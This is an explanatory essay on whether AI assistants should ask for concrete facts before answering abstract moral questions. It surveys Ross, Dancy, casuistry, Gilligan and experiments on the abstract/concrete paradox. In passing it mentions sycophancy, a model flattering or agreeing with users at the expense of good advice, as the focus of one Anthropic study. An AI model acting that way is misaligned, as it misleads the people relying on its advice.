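# Should AI assistants ask for concrete facts before answering abstract value questions?

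## What are the possible replies to an abstract value question?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that reply in ordinary language to whatever a person types. People use them to draft letters, write code and look things up, and also ask them value questions, which are about what is right, good, fair or permissible in private life or politics. For example, "Should euthanasia be legal?" is a value question, whereas "How many countries allow euthanasia?" is a question of fact.

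Many value questions are abstract, meaning that they name a kind of act or policy but leave out who did what, to whom, and why. "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" is a very general example. "Is it wrong to read a teenager's private messages?" is also abstract, but it readily brings to mind a parent looking through a child's phone. "Should euthanasia be legal?" is political, since it concerns a law that would apply to everybody. An assistant can answer any of these straight away in general terms, or it can first try to find out why the user is asking. The choice matters because one missing detail can reverse the answer, but providing it takes effort and the user may find the request intrusive.

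Teachers of rhetoric in antiquity distinguished abstract questions from concrete ones. *The Thesis in the Roman Rhetorical Schools of the Republic* (1951) credits the Greek rhetorician Hermagoras, in the second century BC, with the first clear statement of the distinction. The standard examples come from the Roman teacher Quintilian, who in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920) calls "Should a man marry?" indefinite, because people can argue it without reference to persons, time or place, and "Should Cato marry?" definite. Abstractness comes in degrees, since Quintilian also noticed a case in between. The question of whether to take part in government under a tyrant names nobody, but the mention of a tyrant implies a time and a set of circumstances. A modern example, from Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, is "Should I intervene when I hear an off-color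 joke?", which refers to the person asking but doesn't specify the joke, who told it or who was present.

Quintilian adds that every definite question contains an indefinite one. Nobody can decide whether Cato should marry without some view of marriage. It is harder to say whether the general question, in turn, has no good answer until it is asked about a particular person.

The reply depends on what the general question leaves out. A missing fact is one that the question omits and that would change the assistant's verdict. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that learns to ask clarifying questions about moral situations, gives the example of offering someone a cup of coffee. This is fine in general and polite between colleagues, but irresponsible if the person is a toddler. The answer to "Who did you offer it to?" is therefore a missing fact, while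 the answer to "When did you offer it?" generally is not, because the time seldom changes the verdict. The paper also gives the example of lying to a friend, which is wrong in general but may be acceptable if the lie protects the friend's life.

### Who asks, and how often

People in very different situations can ask the same question. "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" may come from a student writing an essay on honesty, or from a man who lied to a friend last night about having no money to lend. If the assistant asks for details, the man can say what he told her and why, but the student has none to give. A voter who asks about euthanasia before a referendum wants to know how such laws work and the arguments for and against them, while a woman whose father has asked her to help him die first needs to know what the law allows where she lives. The question about a teenager's messages might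 come from a parent who is about to look at them, a teenager who has just found out that a parent did, or someone voting on what a school may monitor. Unless there are earlier messages in the conversation, the assistant sees only the question.

The nearest thing to a count of such requests is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out the conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. About 38,000 qualified, or roughly 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of these and careers 26%, with relationships and personal finance a good way behind. Parenting and ethics, the headings closest to the teenager and the lie, shared less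 than a quarter of the total with three other domains. (Anthropic's main interest was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of good advice.)

Anthropic's 6% figure excludes opinions sought "in general terms", and most abstract value questions are of that kind. A parent who types "Should I read my son's messages?" would be counted, but the same parent with the same worry probably would not be if they typed "Is it wrong to read a teenager's private messages?" The figure is fair evidence that many people bring their own decisions to an assistant, at least among Claude's users, whom Anthropic does not claim to be representative. It doesn't measure how many people ask in the abstract, or how many of those have a case of their own in mind.

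### Four ways to reply

Suppose the question is the one about the teenager, and nothing else is known about the person asking.

An abstract answer responds in general terms, with a principle, a verdict or a survey of positions. For example, an assistant asked whether parents should respect a teenager's privacy might say, "Generally, yes. Teenagers need some privacy, and a parent who reads in secret risks losing their trust." The user gets an answer immediately but has to work out alone whether it applies to her own family.

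A conditional answer shows how the verdict depends on the facts: "If you have a specific reason to fear for your child's safety, such as contact from an adult stranger, reading your child's messages can be justified. If you are only curious, it is wrong." The assistant never learns which condition is true, so the user has to judge which one applies. This works only if the assistant picks the right conditions without help and the user is honest with herself about which one she meets.

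Asking first means withholding the answer until the user supplies facts about a case. For example, an assistant might respond to a question about children's privacy with "Has something happened that worries you, and does your child know you might look?" A parent's reply would let the assistant address her situation, but a user who is writing an essay would have to explain that before getting any help.

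The fourth way is to give an answer and then ask a question: "Usually it is wrong, because it damages trust. Has something happened that makes you think your child is in danger? That could change my answer." In Pyatkin and colleagues' system, the user enters a situation and gets back a first judgement and a clarifying question. One approved reply in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guide to how its models should behave, is similar. Asked "should I buy Acme stock?", the assistant declines to give direct financial advice, says that broad index funds serve most people better than individual stocks, and offers to talk about what got the user interested in Acme.

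Real replies can be hard to classify. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how deep research agents, AI systems that search for material and write up an answer, handled requests that lacked key information. It sorts their responses into three categories: the agent answers without recognising the gap ("Unaware"), recognises it and answers on a stated assumption ("Assume"), or asks before answering ("Ask"). An "Assume" reply is a conditional answer that covers only one case, such as "Assuming your child is in no danger, yes, it is wrong." "Unaware" is harder to identify from the reply alone, because an assistant that missed the gap and one that judged the particulars unnecessary can give the same abstract answer. In the study, "Unaware" was the most frequent category for every agent, and agents that did notice a gap usually made an assumption and rarely asked. The requests were research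 tasks, though, so the proportions may differ for moral questions.

### Three gaps, and a different question for each

An assistant that asks for clarification can ask what the wording means, what the facts of the case are, or what the asker values, depending on which of these it doesn't know.

| The user's question | Unclear wording | Missing facts | Unknown values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to lie to a friend? | Does keeping quiet count as lying? | What was the lie about, and what would the truth have done? | Does honesty matter to you for its own sake, or because lies do harm? |
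| Is it wrong to read a teenager's private messages? | Do you include a monitoring app that the child knows about? | How old is the child, and what has happened? | How much independence do you think a child of that age should have? |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Do you mean only a doctor giving a lethal drug, or also a patient taking one? | In which country, and with what safeguards? | How do you weigh a person's choice about dying against the protection of life? |

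Ambiguous wording is the simplest of these. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) calls a query ambiguous when more than one valid solution is consistent with it, and describes the remedy as a set of user preferences that together single out one solution. Its examples are words like "performance" and "seniority". "Senior staff" might mean the oldest people or those highest in the hierarchy, and research can't reveal which the user had in mind, so she has to say.

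Missing facts are a different problem, because the user may have expressed herself clearly. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, separates requests with several valid readings, each of which leads to a complete answer, from requests that nobody could carry out without more information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) instead groups omitted details, unstated context and multiple readings as ways in which a query can be less than fully specified. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most exact account in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. The answer is known if it is the same in every state of the world consistent with what the user has said. Otherwise the problem is underspecified, and the degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of further facts guaranteed to settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be.

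They illustrate this with a guessing game. The player knows that the animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three more facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs, has feathers) will separate all four, so *k* is 3. A lucky player needs only one, because an animal with gills must be the shark, but identifying the penguin takes all three.

A moral question is underspecified when the verdict depends on details the question leaves out. "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" is underspecified because it covers both a lie that protects a surprise party and a lie that hides a stolen inheritance, and the verdict differs between them. A question about torturing someone for fun is hardly underspecified, if at all, because the verdict is the same whatever the details, so there is nothing worth asking.

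A missing fact is also easier to overlook than an unclear word. Huang and colleagues point out that competing readings are visible in the request, whereas nothing there shows that a fact is absent. Users rarely know what the model lacks, and the model can make an assumption without mentioning it. The assumption is often right, which makes the habit harder to notice. On three sets of multiple-choice medical cases, one mid-sized model chose correctly between 58% and 69% of the time when it had limited information about the patient and couldn't ask for more, and between 86% and 91% of the time when it had full information.

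The comparison with guessing games and medicine is limited because those problems have fixed rules for getting from the facts to the answer. Huang and colleagues also built every problem so that some set of facts would be enough. People disagree about moral rules, so two parents can agree on the child's age, the messages and the danger, and still differ on whether to look.

That disagreement is the third gap, and more facts will not close it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advice, selected 18 dilemmas from a pool of 200 everyday ones because two opposed values each clearly favour a different option. In one, the user asks whether to give up a passion and take a conventional job to meet society's expectations. She could add the salary, the rent and her relatives' opinions, and the answer would still depend on how much she cares about going her own way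 and about fitting in.

A well-known philosophy paper, *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017), proposes software that gathers the facts itself and takes the values from the user. Its advice would always have the form "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do such and such, so the answer is conditional on a value rather than a fact. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that most people have no moral theory to give the advisor. It would therefore ask what the user thinks appropriate in various circumstances and work out her rules from the replies. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that the values people identify with change often, and that people do not always hold them explicitly or recognise them. The objection has some force, since a parent who knows her child's age may well make up an answer on the spot when asked how much weight she gives to privacy.

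An assistant can also answer from its own values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, describes users who repeatedly asked "is this okay" or "am I doing the right thing" about their spending, dating or gaming. The assistant told them what they should do without asking what they themselves thought was worthwhile.

George Mikros, a professor at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, makes a similar complaint about marriage advice. He describes a widely shared video, featuring an educational and social expert from Kuwait, in which an assistant kept recommending divorce in complicated marital disputes. Mikros wants advice systems to "ask questions before making prescriptions" and to let users name the tradition within which they seek advice. One video is weak evidence about assistants in general. It is also an odd example to use in favor of asking questions,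 because by his account the assistant had already received prompts grounded in Islamic teaching and its stance hardly changed. Asking about the couple's faith would have helped only if the answer could change the assistant's recommendation.

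## Why might the right answer depend on facts the question leaves out?

Almost everybody accepts that circumstances can change what is right. Chappell (2005), reviewing Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, treats "circumstances alter cases" as a platitude that no school of moral philosophy can claim as its own. Philosophers disagree about how much the right answer depends on circumstances, and their disagreement affects how much an assistant can truthfully say before it has any details.

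A man with savings tells a friend that he has no money to lend. He may have set the savings aside for his daughter's operation or for a holiday, and the friend may have wanted the money for rent or for gambling. If the man asks an AI assistant only "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?", the assistant has none of these details.

### Duties that hold unless something outweighs them

Two simple theories would each give the assistant a method. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher Ross takes Kant to hold that duties such as telling the truth may not be broken even to relieve distress. On that reading the man did wrong, and neither the operation nor the gambling makes any difference. G. E. Moore held that the right act is whichever produces the most good, so the assistant would have to estimate the consequences of any lie before judging it. Ross thought that neither theory fitted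 what people really believe about right and wrong.

W. D. Ross's theory starts from what he calls prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if nothing else about the act mattered morally. He lists fidelity, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming others, but doesn't claim that the list is complete. Truthfulness comes under fidelity, because he thinks that people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie. Friendship creates a further duty, so a lie to a friend may breach two duties where the same lie to a stranger would breach one.

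These duties can conflict. Ross imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and finds that he could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He would be right to break the promise, but the promise would still matter, so he would feel some compunction and owe his friend amends. When duties conflict, he writes, he must "study the situation as fully as I can" until he forms the opinion that one duty is weightier.

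Someone judging an act has to study the situation because whether the act is right depends on its whole nature. A lie can be wrong in that it breaches trust and right in that it spares someone pain, so the description "a lie to a friend" is never enough to decide whether it was right. Ross compares this to gravity, which gives a body a tendency to move in one direction, while its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. By contrast, a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles whatever its area, because no other property of the triangle can counteract this.

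An assistant that followed Ross could still answer the man's question without asking for more facts. It could say that lying to a friend always counts against an act, that something more important can justify it, and that even a justified lie may leave something to make up for. Ross would regard this as the more certain part of the answer, because he thinks people can know general principles as surely as the axioms of geometry but can have only a probable opinion about whether a particular act is right. Every act has effects that nobody can trace, and he sees no general rules for weighing one duty against another. If the assistant asked about the savings and the loan, it could give the man a more useful but less certain answer.

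### Features that can change sides

For Ross, being a lie always counts against an act, even when other considerations outweigh it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, disagrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

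Dancy's clearest example concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. It no longer gives you any reason to believe that the thing is red, not even one that the drug outweighs. He thinks moral reasons work in the same way. It is usually considerate, and good, to wipe the sweat from someone's forehead, but a torturer's sweat is no reason at all to wipe his.

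A fact can therefore affect a verdict in more ways than Ross allowed. A defeater here is any fact that overturns a verdict, either by outweighing a reason or by cancelling it. If the man's daughter needs the savings for an operation, her need may outweigh the wrong of the lie. If he was bluffing his friend in a poker game about what he had left to bet, the deception was part of the game, so there was no wrong to outweigh. Particularists also describe enablers, which must be present before something else can count as a reason, and intensifiers and attenuators, which strengthen or weaken a reason.

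Dancy's view makes even Ross's cautious answer too strong, because "a lie always counts against an act" is false of the poker game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes one way particularists can still make general statements, by saying that a feature may have a default status, so that only exceptions to its usual effect need explaining. On that account, the assistant can tell the man that a lie to a friend normally counts against what he did, and that if his did not, something about the case must explain why.

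Brad Hooker, a critic of particularism, thinks that describing the feature better removes most of the counter-examples (Hooker 1999, in *Moral Particularism*). Pleasure, for example, seems to make a kind act better and a cruel one worse. Dividing it into sadistic and non-sadistic pleasure gives two features, each of which might always count the same way. Similarly, "lying" would become "lying to someone who has not agreed to be deceived". Dancy replies that the description will keep growing. A promise binds if nobody extracted it by force, if the promised act is not immoral, and so on. The full description would guarantee that a reason is present somewhere in it, but the reason itself would still be just that one promised.

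This dispute matters less to an assistant than to a philosopher. Whether force is part of the reason or a condition on it, the assistant has to know about the force before it can say whether the promise binds. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that a plausible particularism built on Dancy's argument would end up close to the view it opposes. It matters more in practice whether the facts that can change a verdict form a limited set. If they do, somebody could in principle list the things to ask about lies, but if any feature can become relevant, every such list will miss some cases.

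### Reasoning from clear cases

Casuistry, the practice of deciding an unclear case by comparing it with clear ones, offers a way of judging without a list. It flourished in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, then fell into disrepute. Jonsen and Toulmin (1990) set out to rehabilitate it in *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Their interest came from working on a project sponsored by the US Congress to write ethical guidelines for research on human subjects.

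Jonsen describes the method in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*. The casuist sets out the circumstances of the case and the maxims people would cite about it, such as "a friend deserves the truth". She then places it in a series of similar cases that includes a paradigm, a case with an obvious verdict. The similarities and differences between her case and the paradigm guide her judgement. An unusual case sometimes becomes a paradigm itself.

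One paradigm of a lie between friends might be a lie that cheats a friend out of her savings, which is plainly wrong. Another might be a made-up errand that gets her to her own surprise party, which is plainly fine. The man's lie falls between them because he took nothing from his friend, but he lied to protect himself and not to do her a kindness. His lie is closer to the party lie if she wanted the money for gambling, and closer to the savings lie if she lost her flat because she believed him and didn't press him.

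A casuist who hears only the general question has no case to place in the series. She can still describe the clear cases and explain how they differ in who gains, who loses, and whether the friend would object if she knew. The man can then place his own case. He would have to tell the casuist what happened before she could judge a case in the difficult middle of the series.

Critics of casuistry, most famously Pascal, complained that it could excuse almost anything. One example is equivocation, one of the topics Gaffney highlights in a review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Some casuists taught that a speaker does not lie if he silently adds words that make his statement true. Under that doctrine, a man with money could say "I have no money", add "to lend to you" in his head, and be innocent. Attention to circumstances helps an honest person see what matters, but it also gives more material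 to someone who wants an excuse, and an assistant that asks about circumstances takes the same risk.

### Making a principle more specific

In a 1990 article, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a different way to apply a principle to a case: specifying the principle, or narrowing it by adding who should do what, to whom, when, how or for what purpose. Each narrower version must still count as a way of following the original. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* presents specification as a response to principles that are too indeterminate to decide a case, and to the limits of both deduction and weighing. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, says the method appeals because it offers stability, keeping the foundations of an ethical theory connected to its applications.

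The rule "Do not lie to a friend" could be made more specific, as "Do not give a friend false information that she will rely on". A still more specific version is "If a friend asks for a loan that you don't want to make, refuse it, with or without giving your reasons, but do not falsely tell her you lack the money if she will plan around that". This last rule is close to what the man needs to know, though it mentions no particular man, friend or sum.

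An assistant can therefore be much more specific than the question without asking anything. It can pick the situations in which friends most often lie to each other, such as money, affairs, bad news and unwanted presents, and give a specific rule for each. Specifying rules also shows which facts are worth asking for. Given the rule about reliance, for example, the assistant could ask the man what his friend did because she believed him.

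Revising a rule to fit new cases may never end. According to the uncodifiability thesis, nobody can fully state how an act's moral features depend on its non-moral ones. If that is right, every version of the rule will get some cases wrong, and at some point somebody has to use judgement.

### Asking for more as a competent answer

Ross, Dancy, the casuists and Richardson explain why the facts matter to a moral judgment. Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings focused on the person making the judgment, and both held that wanting more detail can be a sign of moral skill.

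Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) discusses interviews about a dilemma that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used to measure moral development. A man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life, and the chemist won't lower the price. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal it. Jake, an eleven-year-old boy, says yes, because a life is worth more than money. Amy, a girl of the same age, won't choose between stealing the drug and letting the wife die. She thinks Heinz might borrow the money, and she worries that he could go to prison and leave his wife with nobody to look after her. The interviewer keeps repeating the question, and Amy sounds less and less sure of herself. Her answers rank below Jake's on Kohlberg's scale.

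Gilligan thinks the scale misses what Amy is doing. Jake treats the dilemma as a question of which right comes first, while Amy treats it as a problem among people who will have to go on dealing with one another, and looks for a solution that the question has ruled out. Noddings observes in *Caring* (1984) that women given a hypothetical dilemma often ask for more information. She thinks they do so to get closer to a real moral situation, in which they could talk to the people involved and see their faces.

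Whether women do this more often than men doesn't matter for AI assistants. An assistant asked about lying to a friend is in Amy's position, because it has been given few details and asked for a verdict. If it asks what the friend wanted the money for, or whether the man could still tell her the truth, it is engaging with the moral problem. Scoring that response as a failure to answer would repeat the interviewer's mistake. Noddings would probably go further and doubt that anyone can say much about the lie without knowing the two friends.

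Her position is hard to apply to everyone who asks the question. The interviewer had no further facts about Heinz to offer Amy, because Heinz is fictional. The student writing an essay on honesty has no further facts to offer either, so the assistant would have to supply the details itself.

### What general answers are good for

According to several philosophers, an assistant that says "Lying to a friend is wrong" has not said something false, even though some lies to friends are not wrong. Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides them. An act is then wrong if it is a lie and that's it. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong in normal conditions, and they count a poker game as abnormal because the rule loses its point there. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to sentences such as "Mosquitoes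 carry West Nile virus", which is true although most mosquitoes do not carry it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, his account also explains why some principles have fewer exceptions than others. A rule against torturing babies for fun may have none, like the rule that bishops move diagonally in chess.

On any of these accounts, a short general answer can be true, but how useful it is depends on how often exceptions occur and whether the person asking would recognise one.

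Part of Hooker's case against particularism is that general principles make people more predictable. People gain a great deal from cooperating, and they can cooperate only if they have some idea of what others will do. Someone who follows a known rule against lying is easier to rely on than someone who decides each time whether to tell the truth. Dancy answers that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. The encyclopedia's survey treats this as partly an empirical question. It adds that the principles Hooker's side defends also have exceptions and need judgement, so people who follow them are less predictable than they first appear.

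Rules can also protect people from special pleading, the habit of finding reasons to exempt oneself from a duty that binds everyone else. Someone who accepted a rule against lying before any money was involved will find it harder to decide that this lie is different. The psychologist George Ainslie found that public resolutions help smokers resist the thought that one cigarette will make no difference, and one small lie tempts people in much the same way. Dancy's remedy for special pleading is to look as hard as one can at the case again. That seems a lot to ask of the man, since he has an interest in what he finds. Dancy is more convincing when he criticizes people who refuse to make an obviously correct decision because it would be inconsistent with an earlier one.

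These arguments were about how people should live, and they only partly apply to an assistant's replies. A general answer is the same for everyone, and anyone can inspect it and object to it. A conditional answer keeps this advantage because it lists in advance the facts that will count, but the man can then see exactly which story would excuse him. If the assistant asks him what happened and only then gives a principle, he has less opportunity to fit his account to the rule, but he has to answer without knowing how the assistant will use his replies.

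John Rawls gives another reason to take general questions seriously. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he describes what he calls reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgements in which she has most confidence, looks for principles that would account for them, and revises whichever side seems weaker when the two conflict, until they fit. Rawls later made explicit that the starting judgements can have any level of generality, from a verdict on a single act to an abstract principle. A person can therefore start from a general conviction without first finding cases to support it. For example, many people are surer that slavery is unjust than of their opinion on any complicated dispute.

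A user who asks whether it is wrong to lie to a friend may already have a general belief and want to know whether it holds up. The assistant can help by stating the principle as well as it can and then testing it against examples such as a surprise party, a friend who gambles, and a dying patient who asks for the truth. Her own experience may be another example, but the assistant has no reason to insist on hearing it first.

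### Why thought experiments leave things out

Philosophers sometimes remove detail on purpose. If two considerations always occur together in real life, the only way to find out whether one matters by itself is to imagine a case without the other.

Ross's argument about promises shows how the right answer can depend on facts the question leaves out. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would do him 1,000 units of good, that breaking it would do somebody else 1,001 units of good, and that the two acts are otherwise equal. If the right act is always the one that produces the most good, the promise should be broken. Ross expects his readers to find this absurd. A defender of the theory can reply that the acts are never otherwise equal, because keeping the promise strengthens people's trust in promises, which adds some amount *x*, and breaking it weakens that trust, which takes away some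 amount *y*. Keeping the promise then produces 1,000 + *x* units of good and breaking it produces 1,001 − *y*, so keeping it may do more good.

Ross responds by raising the other person's benefit to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is as small as one likes. Even after subtracting *y*, breaking the promise produces *z* more good than keeping it, so the theory again requires breaking it. Finally, he imagines two men dying with no one else present, one of whom has made the other a promise. No one whose trust could be affected will survive, so *x* and *y* are both zero. If the duty to keep the promise remains, it cannot come from the effect on trust.

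Asking what the promise was about, or whether the men might be rescued, would restore details that Ross had removed. Similarly, a user who writes, "Suppose that you could lie to a dying friend and nobody would ever know. Would it be wrong?" has fixed the facts, and asking her for more would change the question. People do sometimes have good reasons for refusing a thought experiment's terms, though.

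Dancy distrusts the method of imagining one feature alone to find out what it contributes. He compares it to judging a footballer's part in a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field. If features affect one another, what is true of one feature alone may not hold when others are present. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying the answer about the dying friend to the man and his savings, but it doesn't justify refusing the question, since the user may want to know only what she thinks about honesty when nothing else is at stake.

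### From "it depends" to "tell me more"

The fact that a verdict depends on missing facts doesn't by itself mean the assistant should ask for them. The user must also have a case in mind, know the facts about it and want a verdict on it. And a tailored reply must be more useful to her than one that lists the conditions the verdict depends on and lets her check them herself.

Sometimes a general answer is all the user needs. A teenager who believes that lies between friends are harmless as long as nobody finds out can learn a good deal from hearing that a lie takes a decision away from the friend, even if she never discovers it. This is informative even though there are exceptions. Where exceptions are rare, as with cruelty for fun, asking for details would even suggest that the right details might make the cruelty acceptable.

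Other users want to understand and have nothing to decide. The student is studying how the answer depends on facts. She needs to know why it matters who benefits from the lie, whether the friend relied on it, and whether the friend had agreed to be deceived. An assistant can explain this with invented cases.

When one or two plain facts decide the matter, a conditional answer is often enough, even for a user who has a specific situation in mind. An assistant might say, "If you lied to hide a surprise party, you have nothing to worry about." Reading that takes less effort than answering a question, and the user knows whether the condition applies.

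A conditional answer is less helpful when the condition itself calls for moral judgement. Telling a man who lied to a friend, "If the lie was for your friend's good, it may have been justified," leaves him to decide whether it was, and he has a motive to say yes. If the assistant instead asked, "What did you tell her, and what did she do next?", he could answer without judging himself.

Conditional answers also work badly where several considerations conflict. If Ross is right that no general rule fixes the weight of one duty against another, the assistant can list the duties in advance but cannot say how they will balance. "If your daughter's need outweighs your friend's claim to the truth, the lie was justified" is true, but it doesn't help the man judge whether his lie was justified. For that, the assistant would have to know how urgent the operation was, how much money was left over,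 and whether he could have refused the loan without lying. This is the best reason the philosophers give for asking. Ross also held that even the fullest study of a situation ends in an opinion that may be wrong, so on his view the man could not expect certainty even after supplying these facts.

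## Do people judge better when a case is concrete?

If circumstances can reverse a moral verdict, someone who hears them ought to judge better than someone who doesn't. Experimenters have tested part of this idea by presenting an issue to some people in general terms and to others as a story about a particular person. The two groups often give opposite answers. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong named this pattern the abstract/concrete paradox, and researchers have found it in judgements of blame, legal decisions and gifts to charity. Surveys find a similar gap between support for democratic principles and support for applying them. It is much less clear that the people who hear the story judge better. The experiments also tested only humans, and language models may react differently to added detail.

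### Blame in a determined world

The best-known experiment concerns determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature make everything that happens inevitable. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could deserve blame if determinism is true. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine "Universe A", where earlier events completely cause everything that follows, including people's decisions. When John chooses French fries for lunch there, earlier events made it certain that he would.

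Some of the students were then asked a general question, whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. Before leaving on a business trip, he sets up a device that burns down his house with his wife and three children inside. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible for killing his family.

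If nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be either, so at least one of these majorities is wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, because Bill's story is much longer than the general question and a reader might forget which universe he lives in. Nichols and Knobe therefore tried a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family to death. Half the students who read it said he could be fully responsible, compared with 14% of those asked about people in general. This comparison involved only 41 students. A more realistic experiment described a genetic condition that makes people do horrible things. Students again held Bill, who had the condition and killed his family, more responsible than people with the condition in general.

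Bill's story is more specific than the general question, but it is also more horrifying. To separate these effects, Nichols and Knobe compared a man who stalks and rapes a stranger with a man who cheats on his taxes. Both men are named, and each has committed his offence many times before. *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology* (Mandelbaum and Ripley, 2012) reports that 64% of students thought the rapist could be fully responsible in Universe A, but only 23% thought the tax cheat could be. In a universe where human decisions were not determined, most students thought either man could be fully responsible, so they clearly believed tax cheats could deserve blame. A name and a specific offence did not make most of them disregard determinism, but the rape apparently did.

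An assistant that asks for details may have the same effect on its user. Suppose the man who hid his savings from a friend learns that she lost her flat because she believed him. Her loss is relevant to how much harm the lie did. But he may be so horrified that he also concludes he should have foreseen it, when that depends on what she had told him at the time.

### Judges and the missing certificate

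Professional judges might be less easily swayed than students by how a case is described, since their job is to apply general rules to particular people. *Paradoxo do abstrato e do concreto* (Almeida and Struchiner, 2025) describes two views. A formalist thinks clear rules and long training lead judges to the same answer however a case is described. A radical legal realist thinks judges decide on other grounds and find the legal reasons afterwards, so their training changes only how they justify a decision.

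*Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen, 2020) tested this with cases written at different levels of abstraction. One case concerned a Brazilian law that requires a school-leaving certificate for university entry. In the most abstract version, participants said whether judges should make universities accept people without the certificate. A middle version described a student in the second year of upper secondary school who had passed the national entrance exam but had no certificate. The most concrete version gave her name, Maria, and her school in Rio de Janeiro, and explained that she had won a place to study law and wanted to avoid the strain of retaking a competitive exam.

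In one experiment, 197 people each judged the certificate case, two other cases about rules and one about the principle of human dignity. Each person saw all four at the same level of abstraction, so the researchers were comparing different people, and nobody could notice the contrast and correct for it. Contrary to the formalist's prediction, both lay people and professional judges sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the general issue and the concrete case across the experiments. The effect appeared for broad principles as well as narrow rules, and it was largest among people who scored high on a measure of empathy. Almeida and Struchiner add that it also appeared in Poland, where the legal community considers itself extremely formalist.

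However, Maria's story adds information as well as vividness. She passed the entrance exam, while the abstract version covers everyone without a certificate, including people who failed the exam or never took it. If the certificate exists to show that students are ready for university, her result is a missing fact in the ordinary sense, and a judge could consistently uphold the rule in general and make an exception for her. Almeida and Struchiner concede in a note that somebody might call her situation exceptional. In *Verdadeiras exceções. Almeida e Struchiner e a pesquisa experimental no direito*, a published comment on their chapter, Matricardi objects that the research fails to separate at least three phenomena that fit its definition of the paradox.

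Comparing the middle version with Maria's tests vividness better, because both students have passed the exam. The match is still imperfect, since only Maria's version gives a reason for not waiting. But her name and her school's address should not affect anyone's judgment.

Struchiner and colleagues also showed people both versions of an issue, either together or one after the other, to find out whether they would still judge them differently. The results varied between lay people and experts, and between the first studies and those designed to confirm them.

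### A girl called Rokia

People give more to one identifiable child than to many children described by statistics, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. When a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) examines what happens when people learn about the effect before they decide how much to give.

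In the first of four experiments, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania each earned $5 for filling in an unrelated survey. They then read a letter from the researchers inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter described food shortages in Africa in figures, such as 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed immediate help. The other had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

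Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The lesson made their giving more consistent, but only because gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36. Gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26.

Small and colleagues worried that readers had taken the lesson as a hint that they were giving Rokia too much. They repeated the experiment with 99 people and told half of them that others react *less* to statistics, but the wording made no reliable difference. In a third experiment, with 159 people, those who saw only Rokia gave $2.38, those who saw only the figures gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43, so adding the figures to Rokia's story reduced gifts. In the last experiment, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings,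 but the two groups gave similar amounts in response to the figures.

Unlike Maria's exam result, Rokia's name and age give a donor almost no reason to donate a different amount, because the money goes to the same charity for the same food crisis. Donors can therefore react strongly to a detail that would not change their decision if they thought about it. This matters for an assistant that asks a user to describe her situation, because she will probably include names and faces along with the relevant facts.

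Small and colleagues argue that there is no correct amount to give a hungry stranger, so the only error is treating similar victims differently. They suggest that the effect may even do some good overall, because people who stopped responding to individual children might give less in total. They also mention evidence that thinking harder sometimes makes people more generous. In one study, liberals who were mentally busy gave less help to AIDS patients they blamed for their illness than to those they didn't, but liberals who had time to think helped both groups equally.

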